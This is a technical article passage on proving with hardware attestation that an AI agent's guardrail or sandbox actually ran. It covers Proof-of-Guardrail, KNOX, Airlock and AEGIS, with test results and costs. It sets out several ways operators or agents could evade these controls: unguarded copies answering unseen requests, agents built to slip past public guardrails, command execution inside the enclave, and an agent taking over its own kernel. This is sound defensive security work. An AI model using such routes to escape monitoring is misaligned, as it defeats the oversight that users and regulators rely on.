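1. The developer publishes a wrapper program, f, which contains the guardrail, g, and passes the agent's inputs and outputs through it.
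2. The platform loads f into an enclave, an isolated environment of the kind described above, and records its measurement, m.
3. The wrapper then loads the developer's private agent, A. Because A arrives after the measurement, m doesn't cover it, and the developer can keep its prompts secret.
4. A user sends an input, x. The wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and gets a response, r.
5. The wrapper calculates d = Hash(x, r) and obtains a signed document, σ, that contains both m and d.
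6. The user receives r and σ and makes three checks. The signature must lead back to the platform's published certificate, m must match the public code of f, and d must match the hash of x and r.

The hardware attests only that f was loaded and that a program in the enclave supplied d. The user infers that the guardrail g ran because the public code of f applies g to every response before requesting a signature, so someone has to read that code to confirm that it does.

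In the implementation, f is a complete system image with a small Linux kernel, supporting software and a boot script. The script isolates the network, starts the guardrail and then starts the agent. The agent's only configured route to a language model goes through the guardrail. The measurement covers this launch path inside the enclave, so an image that started the agent directly would have a different measurement.

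The Telegram demonstration is weaker than the main design because it signs the response but not the user's question. An operator could take an attested "Yes, that's safe" from one conversation and present it in another. Signing the question as well would prevent this, and a user could then add a random string to the question as a nonce.

The bot in the demonstration also adds a short summary to its answer, including the line "tee_verified: true", which a bot with no enclave could print too. The evidence is in the full signed document, which the user has to request with a separate command and check. The summary gives only one of the measurements. AWS describes that measurement as covering the applications but not the kernel, so the verifier should compare the others as well.

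### Tampering tests and costs

Jin and colleagues tested the method with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and reply to messages online. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as its model and ran in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a trusted execution environment. They simulated three kinds of tampering:

| What they changed | What gave it away | Trials detected |
|---|---|---|
| A line of the guardrail's code | The measurement didn't match | 10 of 10 |
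| A random byte of the signed document | The signature was invalid | 100 of 100 |
| The response shown to the user | The hash didn't match | 100 of 100 |

These results confirm that the software makes the three comparisons. Perfect scores are unsurprising, because any change to the data changes its hash. None of the trials tested whether an agent could make an unmodified wrapper misbehave.

Running in the enclave made both the guardrails and the agent slower:

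| Task | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-safety check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Response in the content-safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Response in the fact-checking test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

The times varied a lot, so the exact percentages are uncertain. In the content-safety test, the enclave's response times had a standard deviation of about 1.7 seconds. Generating an attestation added about 98 milliseconds, and checking one took about 5 milliseconds.

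The server with the enclave cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that could run OpenClaw. Over 30 days, that is about $138 instead of $7.50. The enclave needs a larger machine because it has to hold its whole system in memory. An operator who already rents a server of that size would probably see a much smaller cost increase.

### A valid proof with a weak guardrail

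The content-safety guardrail used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and caught 54% of the unsafe examples. The other 46% could therefore have passed through and still received a valid proof. The fact checker caught 81% of the false responses.

Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can study it and design an agent whose harmful responses get through. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the method as proof of safety. They recommend that users require guardrails researchers have tested and compared, because most people can't judge a guardrail from its code.

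Part of the guardrail also ran outside the enclave, because the wrapper sent text to Llama Guard through OpenRouter, an online service that gives access to many models. The measurement covers the code that makes the request and acts on the answer, but not the model that produces the answer. GPT-5.1 was outside the enclave too. The wrapper can check that it has reached the genuine service, but the user still has to decide whether to trust that service.

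*VET Your Agent* (2025) argues that trusted execution environments suit agents whose models run locally, but that extending them to models behind an online service would usually require infeasible changes to the provider's systems. One alternative is to put a small program in an enclave between the agent and the service, where it can attest to what each sent the other. This would authenticate the service's answers without showing which model produced them.

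The proof also depends on the wrapper having no flaw that lets the unmeasured agent interfere with it. In *ClawGuard*, the announcement of the software, Jin says the assurance holds only if there is "no arbitrary command execution inside the enclave". That condition is hard for a coding agent to meet, because its job includes running commands. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part of the agent to prompts and other text that can't execute. A coding agent would still run commands that its model proposes, so those commands would need their own sandbox, separate from the guardrail.

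### One attested response among many

An operator could run two copies of an agent, one in an enclave with the guardrail and a cheaper one on an ordinary server without it. If 50 of 1,000 requests ask for proof, the operator could send only those to the enclave. All 50 users would receive genuine proofs, while the other 950 would get unguarded responses.

The operator can see who is asking before choosing which copy answers, so the 50 proofs are not a random sample. A user can protect their own conversation by rejecting any response without a valid proof. This does not prevent actions that no user sees, such as the second copy sending emails or changing files.

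Even within one attested exchange, the signed document covers only the question and the final response, not any tool calls the wrapper checked in between. Several proposals therefore call for a signed receipt for each action. *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) claims that an agent with such receipts can't act undetected, because every valid tool call has to pass through the layer that issues them. But an action that bypasses the layer produces no receipt, so the claim assumes complete mediation, which is what a user would want proved.

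Two later works are more cautious. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that a valid signature doesn't show that a record includes every relevant fact. *CATP* (2026), which describes a system of signed receipts for agents' tool calls, says that checking the receipts authenticates the evidence supplied but doesn't show that the host was honest or disclosed everything.

A service that the agent needs can give a remote user more assurance by refusing requests that lack proof of confinement, as with credentials that depend on confinement. AWS's key management service, for example, can restrict decryption to an enclave with an approved measurement. If the only copy of an email password is encrypted this way, an agent outside the enclave can't use that account, though the operator could still give it a different one.

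### What a proof of sandboxing would have to measure

Proof-of-Guardrail is evidence that a program checked the agent's responses, but proving that a sandbox was in place requires different measurements. The enclave can't replace a sandbox, because it protects the program inside it from the operator and doesn't stop the agent from harming anything outside.

Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) ran into this problem while designing KNOX, a system that lets regulators monitor AI agents. KNOX runs the agent in a confidential virtual machine, a trusted execution environment that contains a whole virtual machine. For each prompt, KNOX determines which system calls, files and resources the agent needs, and blocks the rest with seccomp, Landlock and resource limits.

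Intel's hardware signs a statement that covers the virtual machine's kernel and startup files. But KNOX chooses the sandbox rules later, for each prompt, and the hardware doesn't measure them directly. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that a remote user can't verify from the statement alone that KNOX installed the filters. They propose adding the seccomp program and the Landlock rules to a hardware register that the signed statement includes, but leave this as future work.

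The measured code should apply the rules, confirm that the kernel accepted them, record them in the register, and only then start the agent. If it recorded the rules first and then failed to apply them, the register would hold the same value as if it had applied them correctly.

A sandbox with fixed rules would be simpler to attest, because the rules could be part of the measured image. If someone packaged an agent and a bubblewrap wrapper this way, each of the four claims in "the agent is sandboxed" would need something different from the attestation:

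| Claim | What the attestation would have to cover |
|---|---|
| The wrapper ran | The boot script, which must have no other way to start the agent |
| The restrictions took effect | The kernel, bubblewrap, and code that stops the launch if setup or a probe fails |
| The restrictions are the intended ones | The wrapper's settings, including any chosen at launch |
| Every relevant process is under them | Any hooks, MCP servers and background services that can act for the agent |

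The user would also need a nonce, and a reason to believe that nothing had altered the kernel since it started.

### A sandbox outside the agent's virtual machine

*Airlock*, published in November by Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), describes the closest design to an attested sandbox. The design puts the agent in one confidential virtual machine and the program that enforces its limits in another. All the agent's file and network requests go through the second machine, which also holds the real passwords and access keys.

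Firmware below both machines prevents the agent's machine from sharing memory with anything except the enforcing machine. Neither the agent nor the host can change this rule after setup. A signed statement lets a verifier check four things:

- the software in the enforcing machine
- the identity of the agent's machine
- that only these two machines can access the memory they share
- that the agent's machine can't share memory with the host

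Airlock runs the agent and the enforcement on separate machines, which is a clear improvement on Proof-of-Guardrail, where the agent and the guardrail share an enclave. An agent in Airlock that took over its own machine's kernel would still have to send its requests through the enforcing machine.

Airlock also keeps a more complete record. The enforcing machine logs the agent's connections and file operations, and copies the log to an outside ledger where entries can be added but not changed. A new encrypted web connection opens only after its entry is in the ledger. Abdollahi and colleagues give the example of a booking website that checks whether a request comes from an agent confined under a known policy. A website can do this automatically for every request, while most people chatting with a bot wouldn't check that often. But the ledger covers only this pair of machines, so a second copy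 of the agent elsewhere wouldn't appear in it.

Airlock is still a prototype. It relies on features of Arm processors that no commercial chip offered when its developers tested it, so they used an emulator and a small development board that imitates those features in software. Data throughput between the agent and the enforcing program was 51% to 70% lower than when both ran in one machine. Versions for AMD and Intel processors would need those companies' cooperation.

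Like the other designs, Airlock can't prove that software stays uncompromised after the platform measures it. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) addresses this problem with AEGIS, a system for agents on shared research computers. AEGIS attests to whether the agent's observed actions fit the job it was authorised to do, rather than only to the code that was loaded. It could catch an agent that started correctly and misbehaved later, provided it can observe the actions that matter.
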